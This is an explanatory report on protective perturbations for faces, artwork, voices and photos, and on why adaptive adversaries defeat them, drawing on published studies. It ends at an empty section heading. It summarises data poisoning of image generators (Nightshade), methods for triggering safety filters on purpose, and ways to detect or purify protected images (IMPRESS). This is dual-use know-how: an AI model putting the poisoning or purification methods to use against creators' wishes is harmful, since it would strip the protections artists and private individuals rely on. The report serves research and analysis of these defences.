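# Why protective perturbations fail against adaptive adversaries, and what AI safety can learn from it

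## What protective perturbations are and how they work

Protective perturbations are small changes that people make to images, voice recordings or other data before releasing them, so that AI models fail to learn from the data or process it as intended. Software computes the changes using an existing model and tries to keep them faint enough that people who see or hear the result don't mind them. One of the earliest tools to become widely used, in 2020, was for photographs of faces. Tools meant to protect artwork and speech, and to stop AI models from editing photos, followed in 2023, by which time anyone could download and modify a capable image generator.

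An illustrator who lives on commissions has to post samples of her work online. Suppose she runs each picture through a protection tool first. Someone then downloads about twenty of the pictures and trains a free image generator a little further on them, with her name in every caption. In *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), this training took 18 minutes on average on a low-end consumer graphics card. If the pictures were unprotected, the generator would learn her style and produce new images in it on request. The tool is supposed to make the generator produce images in some other style instead, or images too poor to use.

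In this report, the defender is the illustrator or anyone else who applies a protection before releasing data, and the adversary is anyone who wants to use that data against the defender's wishes. The original papers often reverse these terms, because machine-learning research treats altering inputs to make a model fail as an attack, whoever does it. For example, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) calls the person who alters her own photographs the "attacker" and the company that scrapes them the "defender". *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "protector" and "adversary" instead.

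### The models

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training means running examples through the network, measuring how wrong the output is with a formula called the loss, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model, with far fewer examples. Imitators fine-tune because training a model from scratch is expensive. The original training of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose parameters anyone can download, cost around $600,000, according to Shan and colleagues.

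Many networks contain a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its features. Images that are alike in the respects that matter get similar features. Face recognition depends on this. In the usual pipeline, described in *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021), the operator stores the features of photographs with known names, computes the features of a new photograph, such as one from a surveillance camera, and finds the stored photographs with the closest features. If the stored features are wrong, the search returns somebody else.

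Stable Diffusion and its relatives are latent diffusion models, which have three parts. An encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent. A denoiser works on latents. During training the software adds random noise $n$ to a latent, and the denoiser has to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step $t$ (which fixes how much noise there is) and the caption $c$. Its loss is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over many pictures and noise levels:

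$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|n - n_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$$

To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, while the text prompt guides the prediction. A decoder then turns the cleaned latent into pixels. To edit a photograph, the software starts from the photograph's latent instead.

Fine-tuning usually changes the denoiser and leaves the encoder unchanged. A defender can target either one, by perturbing an image so that the encoder compresses it into the wrong latent or so that the denoiser's predictions on it are badly wrong. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) classifies three of the best-known tools by which component they target, with Glaze and Mist targeting the encoder and Anti-DreamBooth the denoiser.

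### Computing the change

All of the tools rely on the discovery that almost any picture can be altered too faintly for people to see, but enough to change an image classifier's answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. These alterations work partly because many small changes add up. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. If a network's output depended on a weighted sum of them, someone who knew the weights could shift every number slightly in the direction that raised the sum, and together the shifts would raise it a lot. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its shifts mostly cancel out.

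Write $x$ for the original picture, $\delta$ for the change and $\epsilon$ for the perturbation budget, the largest change the defender allows. The defender can look for the change that makes a model's error as large as possible,

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta)$$

or choose a target picture $x_T$ and bring the features of the protected picture, $\Phi(x+\delta)$, as close as possible to the target's:

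$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|\Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x_T)\|^2$$

The usual method for both is projected gradient descent. For every number in the picture, the software works out whether raising or lowering it would help, then moves it a small step that way. It trims any change that exceeds the budget and repeats the process. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023), which introduced a protection for paintings called AdvDM, used 40 steps of at most 1/255 each, with a total budget of 8/255.

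That fraction refers to brightness levels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight levels. A pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 60 is brownish orange, and it stays brownish orange when red varies from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 52 to 68. Instead of capping the change to each pixel, some developers limit a measure of how different two pictures look to people, most often LPIPS. Budgets on the two scales are not comparable.

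Both formulas assume that the defender can compute gradients through the adversary's model, but she usually does not have that model. Probing it with queries is too slow for an ordinary user. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 1,000 queries to a commercial image editor, a modest number for this purpose, would take six to eight hours per picture. The defender therefore uses a surrogate model that she can obtain and relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed against one model to often work on another.

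How often a perturbation computed against one network also works on others has to be measured. Cherepanova and colleagues computed perturbations against single face recognition networks, then counted how often each of eight networks still placed the right person among its 50 closest matches. Without protection, the rate was about 97%. A perturbation computed against one small network cut the rate to 0.4% on that network, but only to 53% on a network of a different design. When they used four networks together as surrogates, the rate fell to between 0.6% and 5.5% on all eight. The other four networks were smaller versions of the surrogates, trained on the same data, so this is good evidence that perturbations transfer between similar networks and weaker evidence that they transfer to less similar ones.

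### Tools that hide a face, a style or a voice

The success rates that follow come from the developers' own tests, and later researchers defeated most of these tools.

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) applies the targeted formula to faces. It picks a photograph of someone very unlike the user and moves the features of the user's photograph towards it. In the paper's example, it moves Gwyneth Paltrow's features towards Patrick Dempsey's. A recognition system trained on the altered photographs associates the wrong features with her name, so it matches a new, unaltered photograph of her to someone else. Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection regardless of how the adversary trained the model, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021, according to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues.

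LowKey, which its developers offered as a website, pushes a picture's features as far from the original as possible in any direction, rather than toward those of a second person. It does this for four surrogates at once, and for a blurred copy of the picture as well. Cherepanova and colleagues tested it by protecting 100 people in a database that also held a million pictures of strangers. Amazon's system put the right person among its 50 best matches for 2.4% of new photographs when LowKey had protected the stored ones, compared with 94.9% for Fawkes and 95.4% with no protection. Fawkes thus succeeded perfectly against Amazon's service in one paper and failed almost completely in the next, but the tests differed a good deal. According to Cherepanova and colleagues, the Fawkes trial on commercial services had used a database of only 50 images. Their own test also counted a match anywhere in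 the top 50, as police compiling a list of suspects might.

Glaze applied the targeted formula to artwork. Shan and colleagues found that the face tools did poorly there because they used the perturbation budget to shift every feature of a picture, including the shape and position of objects, when only the style needed to change. They instead used an image model to repaint the artist's picture in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's, and made the repainted version the target. Because the two pictures have the same content, the perturbation mostly affects style. In their user studies, which drew on more than 1,100 artists, raters judged the protection successful in about 93% of ratings for imitations of historical painters, compared with 4% when the imitator had unprotected pictures. The rate stayed above 85% against countermeasures that Shan and colleagues tested themselves. More than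 92% of the artists were willing to post pictures with the standard perturbation, and about a third would have accepted a plainly visible one four times as large.

Shan and colleagues released Glaze in March 2023 and counted over 740,000 downloads by June. In 2025 the University of Cambridge reported almost nine million downloads for Glaze and its sister tool Nightshade combined. The developers told users that the protection was not permanent and that a future countermeasure might leave pictures already online unprotected.

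*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) allows a change of up to 17/255, about twice the AdvDM budget, and its target is a picture densely filled with the word "MIST". Hönig and colleagues class it with the tools aimed at the encoder, but its default mode both pulls the encoder's output towards the target and raises the denoiser's error. Liang and Wu wanted one perturbation that would work against several ways of imitating a painter and against image-to-image editing. They described Mist as the only method in their comparison that remained effective after cropping and enlarging the picture, but in their own test of one common kind of fine-tuning, it lost most of its effect. On a measure of how closely the imitations resembled the originals, that fine-tuning scored 0.88 on unprotected paintings, 0.10 on protected ones, and 0.72 on protected ones that had been cropped and resized.

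*Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) is designed to protect people from DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that uses a few photographs to tie a made-up word to a particular person, after which the model can put that person into any scene. The perturbation has to disrupt a model that does not exist yet and that will be trained on the perturbed photographs themselves. *Anti-DreamBooth* approximates that model by alternating between training and perturbing. A copy of the surrogate trains on clean photographs, the software computes perturbations that raise the copy's denoising error, the surrogate trains on the perturbed photographs, and the cycle repeats.

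On one set of faces, this raised the share of generated images with no detectable face from 7% to 63% at the standard budget of 0.05. At a budget of 0.01 the share was 8%, about the same as with no protection. At 0.15 it was 80%, but the damage to the photographs was much easier to see. Steering all the photographs towards a common target had worked well for Fawkes but had almost no effect here. Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked about as well on version 2.1, though both versions belong to the same model family.

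Zhiyuan Yu, Shixuan Zhai and Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) published AntiFake, a tool for protecting speech, in 2023. EURECOM's *Safeguarding Voices via Adversarial Examples*, which summarises a presentation of the tool, says it adds slight noise to a recording so that voice-cloning software produces speech that does not sound like the speaker. The developers used several speech models as surrogates, for the same reason as with faces. WashU's *AntiFake* reports tests on six synthesisers, including a market leader, with 24 participants. The first version handled only short clips. Zhang told WashU that he expected the general strategy to keep working as voice technology developed, even if the engineering had to change.

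### Tools that spoil training data

A defender may want to make her data useless to anyone who trains on it, rather than protect a particular face or style. Perturbations with this purpose are called unlearnable examples. Nightshade is more aggressive because it is meant to damage the model.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) takes a picture of a dog with an accurate caption and perturbs it until the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat. The picture still looks like a dog, so the change is hard to detect for both human checkers and filters that compare pictures with captions. A generator trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when someone asks for a dog. Simply putting dog captions on cat pictures has the same effect, but it took 500 to 1,000 pictures per concept. With Nightshade, 50 pictures were enough to spoil 70% to 80% of the outputs for a concept, and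 200 spoiled more than 84%. Glaze's perturbations, tried for the same purpose, needed about 800 pictures. Nightshade's perturbations also transferred between models. With 200 pictures, the success rate was at least 72% whichever of four models was used to compute the perturbations and whichever was trained on them.

So few pictures suffice because a training set of hundreds of millions contains little about any one thing. In the large public dataset that Shan and colleagues examined, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in under 0.04% of the captions. The number needed also depends on how the model is trained. In most of the experiments, the trainer was updating a finished model with 100,000 new pictures. When 250 concepts were attacked at once with 100 poisoned pictures each, the model deteriorated on every subject and scored worse than a generator from 2017, but that attack took 25,000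 poisoned pictures, one for every four clean ones in an update of that size. For a model trained from scratch on a million pictures, the number of poisoned pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures on related subjects. The large commercial-scale models in the study had been trained on an average of 986,000 related pictures per concept. If the same ratio held for training one of those from scratch, an attack would take about 20,000 poisoned pictures per concept, but Shan and colleagues did not test this.

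Nightshade is meant to deter companies from ignoring requests not to scrape. That deterrent depends on many people using it, and it had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. Nightshade does little for an individual artist who uses it, because an imitator can still fine-tune a model on the artist's work.

### Tools that block edits

The remaining aim is to protect a single photograph from being edited. For example, someone downloads a picture of two men watching tennis and asks an image model to put them at a wedding. This involves no training, so the perturbation has to work when the model edits the photograph.

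Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, presented two versions of PhotoGuard, both with a budget of 16/255. The simpler one perturbs the photograph so that the encoder represents it much like a plain grey image. The model still follows the prompt, but the result looks wrong. The stronger version runs the whole editing process and adjusts the photograph until the final output is close to grey and the prompt loses its effect. This takes so much memory that they had to compute gradients through only a few of the denoising steps. Random noise of the same strength left the edits almost unchanged.

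"Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing" promises less than most papers on protective perturbations. It aims to make malicious editing more expensive, and it says that no perturbation would transfer perfectly to later models. Its remedy is as much political as technical. The companies that build image models should supply the perturbations themselves and train each new model to remain vulnerable to the old ones.

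Nasery and colleagues tested such perturbations on the image editors people now use. PhotoGuard and its successors still work on the open models for which they were designed, but gave almost no protection against OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, whose inner workings are secret. Nasery and colleagues' own tool, MIRAGE, targets the safety filter in front of the image generator instead of the generator itself. It shifts a photograph's features towards those of gore or other forbidden material, so that the filter refuses the request whatever the prompt. It succeeded more than 88% of the time on all three services. MIRAGE also relies on surrogates, namely open image-embedding models and open moderation filters, and Nasery and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to protect a picture completely against an adversary who first cleans it with an open model.

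## Why publishing first is a disadvantage: the facial recognition case

Users of these tools have to protect a picture before the adversary starts work on it. The developers of Fawkes knew this and hoped that updates would compensate. Shan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they expected their perturbations to keep pace as recognition systems improved, but warned that the protection might not last, a warning that later came with Glaze too. Ben Zhao, one of the developers, was less guarded in remarks reported by ID Tech Wire. He said that once a model has learned from the altered pictures, "you are continuously protected no matter where you go or are seen."

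Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in 2021 that updates cannot do this job, because an update never reaches the pictures that the adversary already holds.

### One round or many

Researchers usually test a protection as a game with a single round. The defender perturbs a set of labelled pictures, the adversary trains a model on them, and the model has to name the person in a new, unaltered picture. Write $P$ for the protection, $T$ for the training method, $X$ and $Y$ for the pictures and their labels, and $x$ and $y$ for the new picture and the right name. Provided that her perturbations are small enough, the defender wins if

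$$f(x) \neq y, \quad \text{where } f = T(P(X), Y)$$

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this the static game. They add a dynamic game with many rounds because the static game leaves out that people keep posting pictures and companies keep collecting them. In round $i$, the defender posts new pictures under a protection $P_i$, which may be better than her last one. The adversary adds them to the collection and trains on any part of it with $T_i$, the best method then available.

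Suppose Alice protects her photographs with one tool in 2020 and switches to a stronger one in 2021. In 2022 a company that has collected all of them finds a training method that resists the first tool but not the second. It can train on the 2020 pictures alone and then recognise Alice in new photographs. Nothing she posts can change that, because the company doesn't need to train on it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this the retroactive strategy. It works until Alice's face no longer resembles the 2020 pictures, which takes a long time. The paper cites research in which a model trained on pictures of people at 20 still recognised them reliably at 30.

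The defender's task is much harder than the adversary's. To stay unrecognised for $n$ rounds, she needs every protection she has used to defeat every training method that appears in the same round or later, which makes $n(n+1)/2$ pairings. With one round a year for ten years, that is 55. The adversary needs to win only one of them. A new protection tool in the tenth year affects only one of the 55, because the other 54 involve pictures that are already published.

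This is why Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say there can be no arms race. In an arms race, each side can counter the other's latest advance. Here only the adversary can, because a new method that defeats an old protection will keep working on the old pictures, whatever protections are developed later.

The adversary usually knows more as well. A company can keep its recognition model secret, so Alice may never find out whether her protection worked. But a protection tool for the general public has to be easy to get. Anyone could download Fawkes or send pictures to LowKey's website, so a company could run either tool on as many faces as it liked.

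### Training on the tool's own output

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested three tools: the original Fawkes (version 0.3, July 2020), its major update (version 1.0, April 2021) and LowKey (January 2021). They used FaceScrub, a dataset of more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity was the defender. They set aside 30% of her pictures for testing, perturbed the rest at the tool's strongest setting, and left everyone else's pictures unchanged. The recognition system used the usual fixed extractor and returned only the closest match. They ran every experiment with 20 different defenders and averaged the error rates.

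The tools worked against an ordinary extractor called WebFace. The system misidentified protected people in 55% to 77% of test pictures, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

To simulate the adaptive adversary, the researchers treated half of the celebrities as a public set of labelled faces and ran the tools on those pictures. They then fine-tuned WebFace for 500 steps, with 32 pictures per step, to give the right name to both the original and the perturbed versions. None of the defenders was in that half, so the model saw none of their faces, protected or not, during fine-tuning. It still recognised them as well as anyone else. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the study, reports an error of 5% to 8% after this training for protected and unprotected people alike. The fine-tuned model also resisted all three tools on a second collection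 of 150 celebrities, without further training.

Making a model robust is normally much harder, because whoever makes the perturbations can study the finished model and compute new ones against it. Here the perturbations were already fixed, so the model only had to learn to ignore those. Shan and colleagues had tested Fawkes against a model hardened with generic adversarial examples instead of Fawkes's own output. Protection fell to 64%, and they restored it to 100% by allowing a larger perturbation, which users can apply only to photos they haven't yet published.

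Some later developers doubt that a real company would go to this trouble. *Protego* (2025), which presents a newer face tool, concedes that fine-tuning on protected pictures may weaken it, but calls the manual labelling required impractical for a large search engine. But if the tool is public, the company can use it to perturb an existing collection of named faces instead of labelling the pictures it has scraped. In the 2021 experiment, 265 people were enough. The training could also happen by accident. Many people forget to protect some of their pictures, or have friends who post unprotected ones, and a model trained on both kinds under the same name would learn much the same thing.

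An adversary with access to the tool can also train a classifier to detect perturbed pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier on original and perturbed pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. For LowKey and for Fawkes 1.0 at full strength, 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were perturbed (precision), and it caught 99.8% of the perturbed ones (recall). Even at Fawkes's weakest setting, it caught 98.4%. A company could use such a detector to discard protected pictures and keep any unprotected ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worry that police might take an interest in people who try to hide. The detector would be less reliable for that purpose than these figures suggest, because half of the test pictures were perturbed. If only one picture in a thousand were, the same error rates would produce about two false alarms for every correct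 one.

A company might still hesitate if resisting perturbations made its system worse for everybody else. The study avoids this by running two models. Fawkes and LowKey tend to push a person's stored features far away from any real face, so a new picture of her finds no close match. The system can detect this and pass the picture to the more robust model. With the threshold set so that fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures went through both models, the combination was at least as accurate as MagFace, the best ordinary model in the study, and still recognised most protected people. Users could try to ensure a close match by agreeing to imitate one another's features, but the company could then check whether that match was itself a perturbed picture.

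### Waiting for a better model

The oblivious adversary does none of this. It collects pictures, waits for better recognition models and tries them on the pictures it has.

Fawkes 0.3, which accounted for most of the tool's early downloads, substantially raised the error on only one of the seven extractors in the study, WebFace, which its developers had used as their surrogate. Version 1.0 used a newer surrogate, Celeb1M, and produced a 100% error rate on it. It also worked on several older extractors, but it failed on MagFace and on CLIP, OpenAI's general model for matching images with text, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had fine-tuned on faces. The failure on MagFace is more surprising because MagFace is the same general type of network as Celeb1M and was trained on the same photographs, with a different loss.

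LowKey did better. It fooled MagFace and all the other conventional face models and failed only on the fine-tuned CLIP, though that failure needs qualification. CLIP as OpenAI released it identified 83% of unprotected FaceScrub pictures correctly, and its error on pictures protected by LowKey was only 29%. Fine-tuning on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues recovered some of that resistance by averaging the parameters of the two models, with a weight of 0.6 on the fine-tuned one. The blend was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures and had an error of 16% on people protected by LowKey. LowKey therefore doubled the error from 8% to 16%, but people who are recognized 84% of the time have practically no protection. An adversary who knew nothing of LowKey would have had no LowKey results to help choose the blend.

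The release dates also complicate the study's claim that these failures are the effect of time. CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, and MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0. Fawkes 0.3 is older than both models, but it failed on older models as well. The face experiments establish that perturbations often fail on models unlike the surrogates. A company that waits will eventually have such models, so the conclusion about time is reasonable, but it is an inference.

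A separate experiment tested time more directly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed perturbations against four image classifiers that were available in 2015, with a budget of 16/255, and then showed the perturbed pictures to classifiers from the following five years. On the original four, the perturbations cut the share of pictures with the right answer among the top five guesses from 93% to zero. A selection of the later models gave these results:

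| Model | Published | First guess right: clean / perturbed | Right answer in top five: clean / perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% / 8% | 93% / 36% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | July 2017 | 80% / 25% | 95% / 58% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% / 49% | 98% / 79% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% / 26% | 97% / 61% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% / 57% | 97% / 86% |

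The trend is clear but not smooth, since some models from 2019 did worse than the best of 2018. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly ineffective against later models. That is fair for the top five guesses, but the perturbations still lowered the 2020 model's first-guess accuracy by 26 percentage points. However, an adversary can choose a model from any year and needs only the one that is most accurate on the old pictures.

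There is also some evidence from commercial services. In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Fawkes and two other tools against Amazon and Face++, two of the services in the original Fawkes trial. Most protected pictures still matched the same person's original above the service's match threshold. Sample pictures from four further tools all passed the threshold at Face++. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tools used to work and that updates to the services had defeated them. For Fawkes, the earlier results don't quite support this. The 100% protection that Shan and colleagues reported in 2020 was for perturbations computed on specially hardened surrogates. Their ordinary perturbations had protected only 34% of pictures against Amazon and none against Face++, so a weak result in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that Fawkes had become less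 effective. The 2025 tests do show that these tools gave people little protection against current services, even though there is no sign that either company had set out to defeat them.

### Old pictures and stray pictures

Someone who learns that her tool has failed will naturally install the new version. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this upgrade by protecting half of a person's pictures with Fawkes 0.3 and half with Fawkes 1.0. Version 1.0 alone had produced a 100% error rate on the Celeb1M model, but the mixed set produced an error rate of 6% on the same model.

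The drop occurs because the matching rule counts only the closest stored picture, however many others are misleading. Version 0.3 barely affects Celeb1M, so the older half of the collection still had roughly the right features, and new photographs matched them. The company would not need to work out which pictures were old. People who had used the original Fawkes could not recover their privacy by updating it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that some of them might never have posted those pictures without the promise of protection.

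According to the study, a single unprotected picture among a person's protected ones is also enough to break all the tools it tested. Shan and colleagues had found a milder effect in 2020, when protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's pictures were unprotected. Their simulated company trained a classifier on all the pictures, so each unprotected one probably counted for less than it does in a search for the nearest match. *SoK* (2021), a survey of such tools written partly by Fawkes's developers, acknowledges that modern systems need only one unprotected picture. It cites a case in which the company Clearview AI identified someone from a picture showing their face faintly in a mirror.

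An adversary can use a protected picture to find unprotected ones. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a tracker who starts with one protected picture of a person and searches for unprotected pictures of the same face. In the first test, which followed only one person, a single search found 9.37% of them when the starting picture was protected with LowKey. The tracker then added these to the stored pictures and searched again, repeating this until nothing new turned up, by which point it had found 98.69%. With Fawkes, the figure rose from 38.7% to 98.87%. Each unprotected picture found can be used in the next search, so a protection that works nine times in ten in a single search can still fail almost completely when the search is repeated.

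Fawkes's developers had suggested outnumbering unprotected pictures with decoys from a second account. Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020), in *FoggySight*, developed this into a community scheme in which volunteers alter their own photographs. The features a recognition model extracts from these photographs resemble those of the person the volunteers want to protect, so a search for that person returns the volunteers. If the volunteers have access to the model, two to four decoys per unprotected picture are enough. Without access, they need more decoys and more visible changes, but Evtimov and colleagues still brought the identification rate on Microsoft's service below 10%.

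Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that a company can restrict itself to pictures posted before the first of these tools existed, which include no perturbed images or decoys. Clearview AI had already gathered more than three billion images by the time Fawkes appeared. For most people, even a perfect perturbation would have come too late, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that they need laws restricting facial recognition instead.

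### What the argument assumes

No theorem in the study rules out a lasting perturbation, one that would fool every later model. Anyone whose pictures all carried such a perturbation would win the dynamic game. According to ICLR Blogposts, the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept how final its conclusion was. How strongly the conclusion holds depends on some facts about faces, copies and models that could differ elsewhere.

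Facial recognition gives the adversary an unusually large advantage because faces change slowly. *SoK* describes the defender's task as hiding an unchanging face from many adversaries for years, while each adversary can retry without limit and needs to succeed only once. The survey found no existing tool with long-term robustness. The advantage would be smaller if the face changed quickly. Pictures of a small child, for example, presumably become less useful to a recognition system sooner than pictures of an adult.

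The retroactive strategy also requires the adversary to still have the old copies. A company that started collecting today would get only what is online today, so replacing old pictures with newly protected ones could give some protection against it. A law that forced companies to delete the pictures they had scraped would weaken the strategy too.

The adversary's advantage depends on recognition models continuing to change in ways that happen to defeat old perturbations. This isn't guaranteed for any particular model, as LowKey's success against MagFace shows. But the later model doesn't have to be robust in general. It only has to cope with the perturbations already on the pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that CLIP, for example, is still vulnerable to perturbations computed against it.

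Some of the experiments' simplifications favored the recognition system, and others favored the defender. A real database would have far more than 530 people, which makes matching harder, and its labels would be messier than FaceScrub's. But the study counted only the system's first guess, which is easier on the defender than the top-50 count in LowKey's own test. The pictures were also already cropped and aligned, so the perturbations didn't have to survive whatever processing a company applies first.

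Developers have been working on that last difficulty. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) computes its perturbation through a model of the cropping and resizing that every recognition system performs. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) tests its tool against several recognition models and against blurring, noise and compression. Such work can make a protection more effective at release. But the defender in *Unlearnable Faces* still commits to the perturbation once, before any recognition system has processed it, and a test on existing models is weak evidence of how a protection will perform against later ones.

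### Secret randomness

In a footnote, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest how a tool might resist an adversary who trains on its output. Their fine-tuning worked because Fawkes perturbs strangers' pictures in much the same way as Alice's, so a model that learned to ignore the perturbations in theirs could also ignore those in hers. A tool could instead base each user's perturbations on a secret random number. The company could still run the tool, but not with Alice's number. If the perturbations differed enough between users, training on other people's wouldn't teach the model to ignore hers. Encryption software likewise uses a public method and a private key.

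None of the tools in the study did this, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues called designing such a tool an open problem. It is likely to be difficult, because a perturbation has to be faint and still work on unknown models, which limits how many very different perturbations a tool can choose from. The detection experiments also suggest that different tools can produce similar perturbations. A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures caught 99.8% of LowKey pictures, although separate teams had built the two tools. A detector trained on LowKey pictures caught only 44% of Fawkes pictures, so the similarity is only partial.

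Some later work comes close to the idea. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (2024) computes a different mask for each person, but the masks differ because the faces do, so a model trained on other people's masks might still work on a new one. *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) uses real keys, and an attack model trained to recover pictures protected with one key could not recover pictures protected with another. But that method is meant to hide what a picture shows, and people who post photographs for their friends want it to stay visible. Giving every user something different is also far easier when the picture can be changed that much.

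*ConfounderGAN* (2022), which proposes a way to make unlearnable examples, replies to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that the adversary cannot adapt if the data's owner keeps the whole tool secret. Secrecy might suit an organisation protecting its own archive, but it cannot work for a tool that hundreds of thousands of strangers are supposed to download.

Neither kind of secrecy would hinder the oblivious adversary, according to the footnote. A later model that is less sensitive to small changes would be less affected by whichever one Alice's random number selected.

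### Fooling the camera instead

Alice could also leave her online pictures alone and try to fool the system when it scans her face, using patterned glasses, make-up or a printed T-shirt. Researchers call this evasion, and it reverses the order of moves. The company must deploy a model first, and Alice can then choose a disguise designed to fool it. If the company updates the model, she can change her glasses. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that evasion favours the person hiding, and they exclude it from their argument.

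Moving second helps her only if she can find out something about the system, and most operators tell the public very little. She also has to know when a camera might be watching. Evtimov and colleagues rejected evasion because people have little control over the photographs others take of them and may not want to wear odd accessories everywhere. *SoK* adds that evasion protects a person only once. The operator may store the photograph and run later models on it.

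The same problem affects people who alter a photograph before posting it so that a search starting from that photograph fails to name them. A revised version of *Ulixes* (2020), which presents one such tool, cites the 2021 study as a reason to give up on corrupting a company's stored pictures. But an altered photograph also stays the same for as long as it is online. Fan and colleagues tested eight such tools against their repeated search, starting from one ordinary picture of the person. A single search recognised between 14% and 44% of the altered photographs, depending on the tool. After the tracker had added each find to its collection and searched again, it recognised at least 97% for every tool.

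Fan and colleagues suspect that each tool alters all of a person's photographs in a similar way, so that a search can use the first few it finds to find the rest. Their own tool, DivTrackee, varies the changes from one photograph to the next. In tests on existing recognition models, it raised the rate of successful protection against the repeated search by more than 40%.

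## Removing style protection from artwork: the 2024 user study

Training a model to ignore perturbations defeated the face tools, but it failed when Shan and colleagues, who developed Glaze, tried it on Glaze. They used Glazed pictures to make Stable Diffusion more resistant, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time. They explained that a face recognition system only has to pick the right name, which it may still do when a perturbation keeps some of its effect, while an image generator reproduces any remaining distortion. The extra training also made Stable Diffusion's pictures worse.

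An imitator can avoid this problem by purifying the pictures, which means removing the perturbation while keeping the content, instead of hardening the model. In a 2024 study, Hönig and colleagues asked people to compare imitations based on protected art with imitations based on unprotected art. With the best purification method, people preferred the imitation based on protected art in slightly over 40% of cases. An even split would have meant that the protection had no effect.

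### IMPRESS and the reply to it

*IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first purification method aimed at these tools. When Stable Diffusion encodes an ordinary painting and decodes it again without a prompt, the painting comes back almost unchanged. In the paper, a Glazed Monet came back visibly different and closer to Glaze's target style, such as Picasso's Cubism.

IMPRESS therefore searches for a picture that looks like the protected one but also survives encoding and decoding. Write $x_p$ for the protected picture, $x$ for the cleaned one, $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder:

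$$\min_{x} \|x - D(E(x))\|^2 + \lambda \max(\text{LPIPS}(x, x_p) - \Delta,\ 0)$$

The first term measures how much the picture changes when it passes through the model. The second penalises visible differences from the protected picture beyond an allowance $\Delta$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search uses projected gradient descent, as many of the protections do. The imitator does not need the original painting.

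Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 24 paintings per artist and used CLIP to classify the imitations by genre. The artist's genre was among CLIP's top three predictions for 90.8% of imitations of unprotected art, 42.5% of imitations of Glazed art, and 87.0% when the imitator purified the Glazed art first. They rebuilt Glaze from its paper rather than testing the released program.

They also tried to repair Glaze by adding the encode-and-decode condition to its formula. A heavy weight on the condition removed most of the protection, and even at the best setting IMPRESS brought the score back to 81.9%. The two aims probably conflict, because Glaze needs the encoder to misrepresent the picture, and a misrepresented picture is unlikely to decode to the original.

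Glaze's developers ran the IMPRESS code and found that it worked poorly. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) first objected to the choice of artists. Stable Diffusion was originally trained on so many paintings by Monet and Van Gogh that it can already imitate them, whereas most artists who need Glaze are alive and far less famous. When the developers tested two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations made from purified pictures were full of artifacts. Imitations of two historical painters with smooth surfaces, Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, also came out badly. IMPRESS also blurred paintings that had no perturbation to remove.

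In their reply, Glaze's developers also rejected the CLIP score, because CLIP classifies even a very bad Cubist painting as Cubist. Cao and colleagues had taken that score from the original Glaze paper, and the developers had used it themselves until October 2023. The developers' evidence against IMPRESS consisted of unrated sample pictures from a few artists. Neither side had yet asked people whether the purified pictures produced convincing imitations.

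### Adding noise and rebuilding the picture

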